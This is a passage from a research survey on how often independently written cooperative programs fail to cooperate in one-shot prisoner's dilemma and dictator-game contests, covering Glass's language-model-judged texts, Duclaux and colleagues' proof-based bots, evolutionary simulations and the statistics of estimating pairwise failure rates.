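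The disagreement loses far more welfare than settling on either text would. Glass simulated populations in which texts with higher scores become more common. With strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixes ended with Cooperation coalition established and Chivalry almost gone, and the rest ended with the reverse. In both outcomes, nearly everyone shared, and total welfare differed by only 0.3%. After such selection, a pool would hardly contain this failing pair, but strangers writing their first entry have not been through it.

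Glass thinks the all-or-nothing choice exaggerates the problem, since a dictator with more options could show disapproval by keeping only slightly more than half. That may be optimistic. An earlier example tournament allowed any division of the 60 units, and the record of *Round 15* includes the text of an entry called hard-line, which is nearly the same as Cooperation coalition. It gave 0 to selfish and overly generous players alike, although a milder punishment was possible.

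### One-sided defections and borderline readings

All five one-sided defections among the seven conditional cooperators also involve Cooperation coalition or Chivalry, which took while the other text shared. The losers were Intelligence (twice), Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Conditional cooperator. All four base their choice on what kind of text the opponent is, without directly predicting how it will treat them. For example, Universalizability shares with Cooperation coalition because copies of Cooperation coalition would share with each other, but Cooperation coalition still takes from Universalizability. Mirror does predict how the opponent will treat it, and it was in no failed pair.

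Some of these decisions depend on vague wording. Cooperation coalition is supposed to punish texts that are generous to selfish players. Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence all take from Selfish, but they can still count as "overly generous" because Cooperation coalition defines the term more broadly, to include any text that shares without a condition on the other's willingness to share with conditional cooperators. Whether Anti-exploiter's test for kindness counts as such a condition is open to interpretation.

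To see how much depended on the reader, Glass had two other models judge all 81 combinations of dictator and recipient. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decision in 79 and Claude Fable 5 in 78. The five disputed decisions were all borderline:

- whether Intelligence follows a norm of reciprocal cooperation, which seems to concern Conditional cooperator's decision
- whether Cooperation coalition should punish Anti-exploiter, and whether it should punish Universalizability
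- how Chivalry and Conditional cooperator should classify each other, which accounts for two decisions

These disputes affect four of the 21 pairs. The other 17 have the same outcome whichever of the three models decides for either player. Depending on the judge, both players share in 14 to 18 of the 21 pairs, only one takes in 2 to 6, and both take in 1 or 2. The mutual defection rate therefore stays between 5% and 10%, while the rate of one-sided defection ranges from 10% to 29%.

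Misreadings also hurt the player whose text is being judged more than they hurt the dictator. Glass calculates that losing one share lowers a player's payoff about as much as giving five. Players therefore do better to write a text that others will recognise as cooperative, even if it means sharing with a few who don't deserve it.

In eight of Claude Fable 5's decisions, all involving Chivalry, a safety filter misclassified the text as related to cyberattacks and blocked the model from answering. Glass used Claude Opus 4.8 for those decisions instead. A player with no substitute model would have had no move, like a program that crashes.

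### Why "share if they would share with me" has two answers

Suppose two players both submit Mirror. Each should share if the other would, so they follow the rule equally well if both share or both take. Trying to work out the answer step by step never ends, as when two naive mimics simulate each other.

A programmer has to build in a stopping condition, such as a small chance of cooperating immediately. Two of the texts have one. Chivalry replaces the real opponent with a player that always shares, and Universalizability replaces its own match with a population of copies. Mirror has none, so the judging model has to choose.

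Glass prints the model's reasoning for a match in which Mirror is the dictator and Universalizability the recipient:

1. Mirror shares if Universalizability would share with it.
2. Universalizability would share if a population of Mirrors would share with each other.
3. Whether two Mirrors share is circular. The model notes that nothing in the rule favours taking, compares it to tit-for-tat, and concludes that they share.
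4. Universalizability would therefore share with Mirror, so Mirror shares.

Glass acknowledges that the third step isn't a deduction. He defends it as what the author probably meant, because a rule of reciprocity belongs to the tradition of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating, and because mutual taking would punish the opponents the rule is meant to reward. That is a sensible way to read a person's instructions, but it means the cooperation comes partly from the judge rather than from the two texts.

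None of the five disputed decisions involved Mirror, so all three models settled the circle the same way. A model that settled it the other way would make Mirror and Universalizability take from each other. Mirror and Cooperation coalition might do the same, since Cooperation coalition is meant to share only when sharing is necessary and sufficient to get a share back. The number of mutual failures would rise from 1 to 2 or 3 out of 21 without any change to the texts. (Mirror would then take from its own copy as well, so it would qualify only by its author's evident intention.)

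### Who wrote the texts?

Glass used some texts that people had submitted to his tournaments and others that he got from AI models. He does not say which are which or name the authors. Some of the 21 pairs may therefore consist of two texts by the same author, and these pairs cannot be removed as they could be for 2014.

The strategies may not have been written in isolation either. The example tournament included entries called Hard-line, conditional-cooperator and anti-exploiter, and the public records include their texts and the judge's reasoning. The later versions seem to be adaptations of these. The matches also had similar results. In *Round 18*, conditional-cooperator took all 60 units from friend-to-all, just as Conditional cooperator later did from Generous.

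Glass describes the nine texts as archetypes, and each kind of rule appears once, regardless of how many people would write it. The failure rate among real entrants could be well below 5% if most people would write something like Mirror or Conditional cooperator, or well above 5% if many would add their own rule about whom else to punish.

### One model on both sides

When Kimi-K2 writes both programs, the same training and habits shape each one, so a match between them is closer to self-play than the term "cross-play" suggests. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that writing about these strategies in the training data may have influenced the programs. A model asked twice for a cooperative program may well write tit-for-tat both times. Ten runs with one model are therefore more like ten pairs of programs by one author than programs by twenty authors.

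Sharing a language model helps most when the scheme tolerates differences in wording and the programs' writers only need to have the same general idea. It would not solve the problem for programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

In the dictator game, the shared model is the judge, so an author can rely on the same model reading the opponent's text and interpreting "cooperative" the same way. Testing two more models as judges makes this less worrying, since the results for 17 of the 21 pairs did not depend on which model judged them, but two of the three models come from Anthropic.

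Other researchers have also used one model throughout a tournament, which is convenient. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, for instance, every agent in a given tournament ran on the same small model. There is some reason to expect different results when paired agents run on different models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models and ten cooperation games, and its main finding is that models from different companies and generations differ in how they cooperate, even though they play competitive games alike.

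Several studies have part of the design needed to test this with programs. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models for complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of single moves, and simulated populations that used them. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, but the models played the game themselves instead of writing programs that read each other. Oesterheld mentions running a small "open-prompt" prisoner's dilemma contest with a cash prize in his piece for the Cooperative AI Foundation, but gives no results there.

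The closest work from 2026 is *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, published in November, which examines how independently developed agents coordinate without having practised together. Its games are fully cooperative, so an agent has nothing to gain by exploiting or punishing its partner. Selbram's program, BloodyShrimp's program and Cooperation coalition all failed with other cooperators at least partly because they had rules for exploiting or punishing other programs.

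## What do simulations over sets of program designs show?

Each contest and experiment so far tested only one mix of programs, the one its entrants or language models happened to write. A simulation can start from many mixes, but someone must first work out how each design treats every other.

The most thorough simulation, by Duclaux and colleagues, uses eight programs. If authors choose among them at random, only about a third of first meetings end in mutual cooperation. When successful programs become more common over time, all 1,000 simulated populations end up fully cooperative.

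### A model with three schemes

The simplest version needs only arithmetic. Suppose that a share *q*ᵢ of authors use cooperation scheme *i*. The compatibility matrix *M* has a 1 in row *i*, column *j* if programs using schemes *i* and *j* cooperate with each other, and a 0 if they don't. For two authors picked at random, the chance that the first uses scheme *i* and the second uses scheme *j* is *q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ, so:

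failure rate = 1 − Σ *q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ*M*ᵢⱼ, summed over every *i* and *j*

If 50% of authors use one scheme, 30% use a second and 20% use a third, and each scheme cooperates only with itself, then two randomly chosen authors use the same scheme with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The other 62% of pairs fail to cooperate, even though every program cooperates with a copy of itself.

If the first two schemes are compatible, pairs that combine them also cooperate. These pairs make up 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 30% of all pairs, so the failure rate falls to 32%.

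If each program works with probability 0.8, independently of the others, both programs work in only 64% of pairs. If a broken program never achieves mutual cooperation, every success rate therefore falls to 64% of its previous value.

| Schemes that cooperate with each other | Failure rate if every program works | Failure rate if 80% work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 76% |
| First and second | 32% | 56% |
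| All three | 0% | 36% |

Failure here covers every outcome short of mutual cooperation, including one-sided defections and crashes, so these figures are not mutual defection rates.

The model also assumes that there are very many authors and that they choose independently. With only ten authors, split five, three and two, 31 of the 45 pairs (69%) would fail, because nobody is paired with themselves. The model also simplifies by using 0.8 for every scheme, since a complicated scheme leaves more room for coding errors.

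The most important assumption is that two people who choose the same scheme will write compatible programs. This is false for copy-matching, where programs cooperate only if their texts are identical. If the most popular scheme in the example were copy-matching, the failure rate would be 87% instead of 62%, even though every program would pass a test against its own copy.

With two incompatible schemes, about 95% of authors would have to choose the same one to get the failure rate down to 10%. Flexible programs help much more than greater agreement among authors. If the third scheme cooperated with both of the others, the failure rate would fall from 62% to 30%, even though only a fifth of authors use it and the two larger groups still fail with each other.

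Researchers who train agents to work together use a similar description. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a set of policies, where a policy is an agent's rules for choosing actions. The sets can overlap because an adaptive agent can follow whichever convention its partner uses. The paper identifies the conventions from the agents' cross-play scores. Agents with fixed conventions fell into distinct clusters, and they did well with partners from their own cluster but badly with partners from other clusters.

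### Guessing the shares

Anyone with the source code can fill in the matrix by running the programs. The shares are harder to find because they depend on which programs people will write.

Before the 2013 deadline, Illano ran a private contest in Python that was in effect an attempt to estimate both. It left out strategies that needed a function to predict the opponent perfectly, because nobody knew how to write one. The always-cooperate program that Illano later submitted lost mainly to random players and defectors in these trials, and Illano thought that sophisticated programs would not defect against it if they were designed to fool simpler ones. Many of the programs in the real contest did cooperate with it, but the trials provided little information about how many people would enter each kind of program.

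Authors with similar backgrounds may converge on the same scheme, which would make failure less common. *PopGen* (2026) offers at most suggestive evidence of this. It describes five experiments in which four agents, each trained from a different random starting point, learned to meet a partner at one of four landmarks. In one experiment, all four agents settled on the western landmark. If each agent had picked a landmark at random, the chance of all four matching would be under 2% in any one experiment and about 8% in at least one of the five. *PopGen* treats such convergence as a problem because it aims for a varied population, but convergence would help strangers who need to cooperate.

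### Eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues wrote computer-checked proofs of how each of their eight programs plays against every other. They took some of the programs from the 2013 contest. The names DBot, EBot and OBot seem to come from the letters that *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* assigned to the entries by skepsci, Devin Bayer and caa. OBot matches BloodyShrimp's description of caa's rule.

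| Program | Rule | Cooperates with its own copy | Other programs with which it reaches mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperate | Yes | 4 |
| DefectBot | Always defect | No | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | Do what the opponent would do to CooperateBot | Yes | 3 |
| DBot | Do the opposite of what the opponent would do to DefectBot | No | 1 |
| OBot | Cooperate only if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | No | 1 |
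| EBot | Defect if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperate if it would cooperate with CooperateBot or a plain mimic | Yes | 1 |
| DupocBot | Defect unless there is a proof that the opponent will cooperate | Yes | 2 |
| CupodBot | Cooperate unless there is a proof that the opponent will defect | No | 4 |

(TitForTatBot plays a single round, so it simulates the opponent instead of responding to earlier moves.)

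The last column is a count from the paper's table of outcomes. Of the 28 pairs of different programs, 8 reach mutual cooperation, 13 end in one-sided defection and 7 in mutual defection. Two programs that both cooperate with a third do not always cooperate with each other. For example, TitForTatBot cooperates with both DupocBot and CupodBot, but those two do not reach mutual cooperation when paired.

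Two of the 13 one-sided defections, DupocBot's matches with DBot and EBot, depend on an unsolved problem in logic. EBot cooperates with DupocBot partly because DupocBot defects against DefectBot after failing to find a proof that DefectBot will cooperate. To prove that EBot will cooperate, DupocBot has to prove that this search fails, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within the same length limit. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that it doesn't, so DupocBot defects while EBot cooperates. If the proof does fit, both programs cooperate.

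### How often do the conditional cooperators fail?

Only three of the eight programs, TitForTatBot, EBot and DupocBot, are conditional cooperators, meaning that they cooperate with their own copies and defect against DefectBot. A set of twelve programs adds a fourth, CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation would imply its opponent's.

Duclaux and colleagues also worked out the results for a version of PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. This requirement runs into the same unsolved problem, and if the proof doesn't fit, PrudentBot defects even against a copy of itself. In that case, it counts as a conditional cooperator only because it was evidently meant to be one.

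The paper gives no failure rates for these programs, but its outcomes yield the following counts.

| Programs | Does the disputed proof fit? | Pairs | Both cooperate | One-sided | Both defect | Mutual defection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TitForTatBot, EBot, DupocBot, CIMCIC | No | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| The same four | Yes | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| The four and PrudentBot | No | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 30% |
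| The four and PrudentBot | Yes | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The first row shows how misleading the mutual defection rate can be on its own. It is zero, yet half of the pairs fail.

Whichever way the problem is resolved, TitForTatBot fails to cooperate with PrudentBot and EBot. It bases its move on how its opponent treats CooperateBot, and both programs defect against CooperateBot. PrudentBot also defects against TitForTatBot, while EBot cooperates and loses. In 2013, selbram's program would have been incompatible with So8res's mimics for much the same reason.

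A programmer can also choose a good test but misjudge what it does. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, and they expected it to cooperate with an always-cooperate program. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent once its limit on proof length is large enough. Suppose there were a proof that the program will defect. Then the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" would be trivially true because the program won't cooperate. The program would find a proof of that statement and defect. Since a proof that the program will defect would lead it to defect, Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

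In the three-scheme model, such a program would count among the 20% that are broken, even though it runs exactly as its author wrote it.

### Twenty-one equilibria

Duclaux and colleagues next asked which programs players would choose if each wanted the highest score. Each player scores 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other player loses 1.

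A player may also choose a program at random with fixed odds. Whole ranges of odds can be in equilibrium, so Duclaux and colleagues list the 21 corner points of those ranges, called extreme equilibria. All the other equilibria can be built by mixing these.

| Chance of mutual cooperation | Odds that either player can use | Extreme equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DupocBot only | 16 |
| | CooperateBot 2/3, DupocBot 1/3 | |
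| | TitForTatBot 2/3, DupocBot 1/3 | |
| | CooperateBot 2/3, TitForTatBot 2/9, DupocBot 1/9 | |
| 11/18 | CooperateBot 1/2, OBot 1/3, EBot 1/6 | 1 |
| 0 | DefectBot only | 4 |
| | DefectBot 2/3, OBot 1/3 | |

The two players can use different odds. Each can use any of the four sets in the first group, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 equilibria, and the last group likewise gives 2 × 2 = 4. The totals therefore don't show how likely cooperation is.

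DupocBot appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9, because a player could otherwise score more by defecting against the other two cooperators. Against a player who uses CooperateBot two-thirds of the time and DupocBot one-third, DefectBot averages 3 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 2 points, the same as a cooperator. With any less DupocBot in that mix, DefectBot would score more than a cooperator.

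The formula from the three-scheme model reproduces the equilibrium at 11/18. CooperateBot cooperates with its own copy and with OBot, and EBot cooperates with its own copy, so the chance of mutual cooperation is 1/4 + 2 × (1/2 × 1/3) + 1/36 = 11/18, or 61%. Of all matches, 28% end in one-sided defection and 11% in mutual defection, for a total failure rate of 39%. Neither player can do better by switching, so a player who cares only about points has no reason to fix this.

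### First meetings and selection

To study how a population would reach an equilibrium, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows whenever it scores above average. They started 1,000 populations from different mixes of the eight programs, drawn so that every possible mix was equally likely.

All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot survived together in 955 of them. In the other 45, DupocBot survived with TitForTatBot (30), alone (8) or with CooperateBot (7). DupocBot's final share was never below 15%.

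Averaged over all possible starting mixes of the eight programs, two random members fail to reach mutual cooperation in two-thirds of first meetings. Of all first meetings, 36% end in one-sided defection and 31% in mutual defection. The paper does not report these rates. The chance that both members use a particular program is 1/36 on average, and the chance that the first uses one particular program and the second a different one is 1/72. Four programs cooperate with their own copies, and eight pairs of different programs cooperate, each of which can meet in two orders. The average chance of mutual cooperation is therefore 4/36 + 16/72 = 1/3.

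The failure rate falls from an average of 67% to zero because selection changes each program's share of the population. The programs themselves, and which pairs of them cooperate, stay the same.

In the three-scheme model, suppose that mutual cooperation gives each program 3 points and that every failure is a mutual defection that gives each 1 point. The largest group, with half the authors, averages 2 points because half its opponents use the same scheme. The smallest group, with 20% of authors, averages 1.4. If each scheme's next share is proportional to its current share times its average score, the failure rate falls from 62% to 58%, 50%, 38%, 24% and 12% over five generations. The largest group's scheme takes over because it started with the most authors, and the smallest group's scheme would lose even if it were easier to write and harder to exploit.

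The first-meeting rate applies to strangers who each write one program without seeing the others. The later rate applies to people who can watch results and copy what succeeds, as entrants might after several contests with published code. Using the later rate for strangers would make cooperation look much easier than it is.

The choice of programs also affects the two rates differently. Duclaux and colleagues kept their set small because adding a program that does strictly worse than another against every opponent leaves the equilibria unchanged. That is sensible for studying equilibria, but people do submit bad programs, and each one affects the failure rate at first meetings.

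### Other sets of programs

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulation with three other sets, using 1,000 starting populations for each. The third column is calculated from their outcomes in the same way as the one-third figure above.

| Set of programs | Extreme equilibria | Average mutual cooperation at first meeting | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven (without CupodBot) | 21 | 29% | 100% |
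| Eight | 21 | 33% | 100% |
| Ten (with two "troll" programs) | 35 | 40% | 97.5% |
| Twelve (with CIMCIC and its mirror image as well) | 69 | 41% | 100% |

A troll program cooperates with every program except one named target. In the set of ten designs, a troll targeting DupocBot left 23 populations still stuck in full defection when the longest simulations ended. The troll cooperates with DefectBot, which earns 3 points from the match, but defects against DupocBot, which earns nothing. DupocBot can then become so rare that it hardly ever meets a copy of itself. Adding CIMCIC to the set solved this, because CIMCIC plays much like DupocBot but isn't the troll's target.

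Programs in the set of ten cooperate more often at first meetings than those in the set of eight, but the set of ten is the only one in which some populations failed to reach full cooperation. A high rate of cooperation at the start therefore does not guarantee a high rate later.

These results also depend on the unsolved problem about proof length. If the disputed proofs fit, DupocBot cooperates with DBot and EBot, and average cooperation at first meetings in the set of eight rises from 33% to 39%. But only 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting at the end.

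These results all assume that programs can read each other perfectly. In another version, each program received only a signal giving the probability that its opponent was each of the eight programs. It cooperated if the programs it would normally cooperate with had a combined probability above a threshold. In one case, the threshold was 80% and the signal tended to confuse programs that behave alike. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, there was no cooperation in equilibrium. When it removed 48%, every simulated population reached full cooperation.

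### Programs that learn from each other

In an older experiment, reported in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020), two learning agents repeatedly played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and adjusted their strategies after each round. Each agent could predict how the other would play against it, but had to ignore its prediction at least 0.1% of the time to keep the predictions from going on forever. The available strategies included the mimic that cooperates immediately with a small probability.

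Simple learners, which changed their strategies in whatever direction raised their own payoff, always ended up defecting. This happened even when they started as near-mimics that predicted their opponent about 95% of the time and usually copied its move. Cooperation began to decline after a few hundred rounds.

The decline happened because the learners became too generous. Against an opponent that is almost a perfect mimic but sometimes acts at random, always cooperating scores slightly better than copying, because it avoids retaliation for accidental defections. Each learner therefore relied less on its predictions, which weakened the other's reason to cooperate.

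Learners that considered how their own changes would affect the opponent's next change did much better than the simple learners. With a suitable setting for how far ahead to look, they reached mutual cooperation in almost all of 100 experiments. Hutter's finding that learners fail to cooperate therefore applies only to the simple ones, not to transparent learners in general.

Hutter also paired learners that looked ahead by different amounts, which comes close to a cross-play test of varied designs. For one of the two learning methods, mixing the settings did not lower the average payoff, which was 29.1 between learners with different settings and 27.9 between learners with the same setting. These averages are calculated from the payoffs Hutter lists, where full mutual cooperation would pay 30 and mutual defection 10. However, each pair had adapted to each other for 1,000 rounds before Hutter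 measured the payoff, so the result is weak evidence of how well learners cooperate when they first meet.

### Has anyone tested randomly chosen cooperators?

No study seems to have simulated the problem directly. A direct simulation would generate many conditional cooperators at random, or make small changes to known ones, and count how often they fail to cooperate with each other in a prisoner's dilemma.

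Wolski and colleagues came closest to testing independently written programs. They used 22 versions of one training method, varying details such as the type of neural network, the number of layers and the initial weights. But their agents shared a single reward and had no reason to defect. Having separate teams write the method from scratch would have been a better test, but they considered it too expensive.

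Other studies address only part of the question. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the probability that a randomly generated program for the repeated game will cooperate throughout with a copy of itself, but it doesn't cover pairings of different programs. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) follows populations of evolving machine-code programs, some of which steal energy from others. Nobody wrote these programs to cooperate, so their failures don't show how often programs written for that purpose fail.

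The theory of proof-searching programs is a natural source of random designs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) defines a class called modal agents, whose moves depend only on what they can prove about how the opponent plays against them and against certain simpler programs. The class includes PrudentBot but excludes copy-matchers, because a modal agent can't respond to how its opponent's code is written. Critch and colleagues note that an algorithm can work out the result of any match between two modal agents in finite time, if the agents themselves have unlimited time to search for proofs.

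A researcher could therefore generate thousands of such rules, keep those that cooperate with their own copies and defect against DefectBot, and calculate how every pair would play. The resulting compatibility matrix would be much larger than any contest has produced. It still wouldn't show how common each rule is among the programs people write, because people don't choose rules at random, and it would leave out copy-matching programs.

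## How much can so few programs tell us?

The 2014 contest had the largest group of conditional cooperators of the three contests, with eight programs. Eight programs form 28 pairs, but those pairs provide much less information than 28 unrelated matches would. If programs like these fail to cooperate with each other half the time, an estimate based on eight of them will typically miss the true rate by about 17 percentage points. Reducing that error to 5 points would take programs from about 82 authors. Only 74 programs competed in the three contests combined, and many weren't conditional cooperators.

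### Why pairs are not independent

The bug that made nshepperd's program crash probably accounts for 4 of the 10 pairs in the wider count for 2013. Fixing it could have changed all four results together, so the ten pairs are not independent in the way that ten coin tosses are.

The estimate itself is just the share of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that fail, where *n* is the number of authors. Hoeffding (1948), in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, worked out the general theory of averages like this one. Ferguson (2005), in *U-Statistics*, derives the variance, which for pairs comes to:

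variance = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × [2(*n* − 2)*z*₁ + *z*₂]

Here *z*₂ is the variance of one pair's outcome, scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If half of all pairs fail, *z*₂ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *z*₁ is the covariance between the outcomes of two pairs that share a program. It is positive if a program that has failed with one partner is more likely to fail with another.

Each program has its own failure rate, the chance that it fails with a partner picked at random. Ferguson shows that *z*₁ equals the variance of these rates. A *z*₁ of 0.05 therefore means that the rates typically differ from their average by about 22 percentage points. If the average is 50%, one program might fail with 28% of partners and another with 72%.

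With eight programs, a failure rate of one half and a *z*₁ of 0.05, the calculation goes like this:

1. Each pair shares a program with 12 others, because each of its two members has six other partners.
2. Those 12 covariances add up to 12 × 0.05 = 0.60. Adding the pair's own variance of 0.25 gives 0.85.
3. Dividing by the 28 pairs gives a variance of 0.030.
4. The square root is 0.17. This is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

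An analyst who wrongly treated the 28 pairs as independent would leave out the 0.60 and get a standard error of 0.09. *Dyadic Regression* (2019), a statistical paper on data about pairs, warns that standard software makes this mistake by default and drops the largest part of the variance. The 95% interval around an estimate of 50% would then be about 31% to 69%, when it should be closer to 16% to 84%. The 28 pairs give about as much precision as eight independent pairs would.

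Adding authors improves precision less than you would expect from the number of pairs. Going from eight authors to sixteen would more than quadruple the number of pairs, to 120, but would reduce the standard error only from 0.17 to 0.12.

### The same failure rate, three different samples

The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and *z*₁ depends on why programs fail. In each row below, half of all pairs fail.

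| Why pairs fail | *z*₁ | Standard error with 8 programs | Authors needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of authors use one scheme, half use another, and the two are incompatible | 0 | 0.09 | 15 |
| The worked example | 0.05 | 0.17 | 82 |
| 29% of authors write a broken program that fails with everyone | 0.10 | 0.23 | 166 |

Broken programs are the largest source of error in the estimate. A sample of eight programs might contain no broken ones or five, and each broken program spoils all seven pairs that include it.

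With two equally popular schemes, every program fails with half of all possible partners, so no program is worse than any other and *z*₁ is zero. Ferguson calls this case degenerate. The standard error is small, but the estimate can fall much further below the true rate of 50% than it can rise above it. If the eight programs split four and four, 16 of the 28 pairs fail, or 57%, which is the highest figure any split can give. A split of seven and one gives 25%. The usual interval of two standard errors on either side doesn't describe this well because it treats errors in both directions alike.

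We don't know how large *z*₁ is for real cooperative programs, but there is recent evidence on a related kind of failure. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how often each of the 703 pairs among 38 language models gave the same wrong answer, allowing for chance. Depending on the benchmark, differences between individual models accounted for 61% to 85% of the variation between pairs (measured on ranks). In the worked example above, differences between individual programs account for only 40%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each score in the study averages over many questions, while a pair of programs may play only once. Still, 0.05 doesn't look like an especially pessimistic guess for *z*₁.

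### Resampling programs instead of pairs

Nobody knows *z*₁ in advance, so an analyst has to estimate the uncertainty from the programs at hand. One way is to leave out each program in turn and see how much the failure rate changes.

The seven conditionally cooperative texts in Glass's dictator game are a convenient example because he published every decision. In six of their 21 pairs, or 29%, at least one text did not share. This count includes one-sided defections because only one pair defected mutually, which is too few to analyze. The table is calculated from his decisions.

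| Text left out | Failures among the other 15 pairs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation coalition | 2 | 13% |
| Chivalry | 3 | 20% |
| Intelligence | 4 | 27% |
| Anti-exploiter, Universalizability or Conditional cooperator | 5 | 33% |
| Mirror | 6 | 40% |

Leaving out a single text can move the rate to anywhere from 13% to 40%. The variance formula, with *z*₁ and *z*₂ estimated from the same 21 pairs, gives a standard error of 0.13, compared with 0.10 if the pairs were independent. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, prove that a suitably adjusted leave-one-out calculation always gives exactly the same answer as the formula. (Glass chose his texts as archetypes, so 0.13 is a demonstration of the method. It isn't a measure of how far 29% might be from the rate among real entrants.)

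The other common method is the bootstrap, which imitates running the contest again with new entrants:

1. Draw seven texts at random from the seven, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will come up twice and others not at all.
2. Look up the outcome of every pair among the texts drawn.
3. Calculate the failure rate.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

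If one draw includes Cooperation coalition twice and leaves out Conditional cooperator, the failures of both copies count, and 9 of 20 pairs fail, or 45%. There are 20 pairs instead of 21 because the two copies should not be paired with each other. That would be self-play, which nearly always succeeds and would lower the failure rate. Tieman and Markou leave such pairs out when they resample their 38 models, while Fogliato and colleagues assign them the overall average.

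Drawing at random from the 21 pairs instead of the seven texts again treats the pairs as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. Another method, which face recognition researchers have used for years, is also wrong. It draws individuals at random but includes all of each individual's comparisons with the original sample, so only one side of each pair varies. The bias that Fogliato and colleagues derive implies that, in a large sample, this method's variance estimate is only about a quarter of the true variance, so its standard error is about half as large as it should be.

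They also simulated two face-matching algorithms with the same true error rate and tested each on five photographs of each of 50 people. This gives more than 30,000 comparisons between different people, but many of them involve the same people. Intervals that ignored this overlap would have led a user to conclude wrongly that one algorithm was worse.

Many people submitted several programs in 2023. Programs by the same author are likely to share habits and mistakes, so the analyst should sample authors rather than individual programs, and include all of each sampled author's programs.

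Resampling by individual also has faults in small samples. Fogliato and colleagues find that it tends to overstate the variance, and *Network Data* (2019), a review of such methods, notes that some versions are too cautious when pairs that share a member are unrelated. With seven or eight programs, an interval that is too wide is a smaller problem than one that is too narrow.

### What if no pair fails?

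The bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty if all 28 pairs cooperate. Every draw then also shows no failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though eight programs are too few to show that failure never happens.

Doctors face a similar problem when estimating the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple rule: after *n* patients without a complication, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. For 28 pairs, just short of that minimum, the rule gives a limit of about 11%, but it assumes that the cases are independent.

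Using each program only once gives a safe upper limit on the failure rate. Eight programs form four pairs with no program in common, and those four pairs are independent. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that all four cooperate is (1 − *p*)⁴. This falls to 5% when *p* is 53%, so 53% is the upper limit.

Eight programs can succeed in all 28 pairings even when the failure rate in the whole population is high, because the sample may happen to include no broken programs. Suppose that 31% of authors write a program that fails with everyone. There is a 5% chance that eight random authors include none of them, in which case all 28 pairs succeed. In the whole population, 53% of pairs would fail.

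Fogliato and colleagues get nearly the same result with a different method. They recommend a version of the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that still works close to zero, and they keep the effective sample size at or above half the number of individuals. Eight programs with no failures then count as four observations, which gives an upper limit of 49%.

The zero counts reported so far are even weaker evidence. None of the three pairs in the narrower 2013 count ended in mutual defection, but three programs contain only one independent pair, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 95%. By this method, a contest with no failures would need 58 authors to show that the rate is below 10%. Treating all the pairs as independent would make nine authors seem enough.

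A single failure is hardly easier to interpret. In the stricter count for 2014, one of 21 pairs among seven programs failed. No program failed twice, so the estimate of *z*₁ is slightly negative. A variance can't be negative, so this means only that there is too little data to estimate it. The upper limit of the Wilson interval would be about 23% if the 21 pairs were independent, and about 60% if they carried only as much information as three independent observations. The observed failure rate of 5% is compatible with either.

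### Repeating the matches

The uncertainty described so far comes from which authors happened to enter. The same pool can also give different results from one run to the next, because some programs move at random and others change their answer when a simulation runs slightly slow. Repeating the contest averages out this variation between runs.

Repetition does little to reduce the uncertainty about authors. Tieman and Markou split the variance into two parts. Differences between individual programs contribute 4*z*₁/*n*, which in the worked example is 4 × 0.05/8 = 0.025. Everything else, including random moves, contributes 0.005. Even if repetition removed all of the 0.005, the standard error would fall only from 0.17 to 0.16.

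The 100 reruns of the 2013 contest, for example, averaged out luck and so measured much more accurately how those 21 programs did against each other. They could not show how a different 21 would have done. One reader complained in the comments on *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* that the outcome had depended heavily on which strategies people submitted.

### A different pool

The best evidence of how much the pool matters comes from the second of Robert Axelrod's two tournaments, held around 1980. The code for all 63 entries survives. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original Fortran working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times.

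Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which Axelrod had ranked third, won another 31%. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, so with different random numbers a little-known strategy could easily have won.

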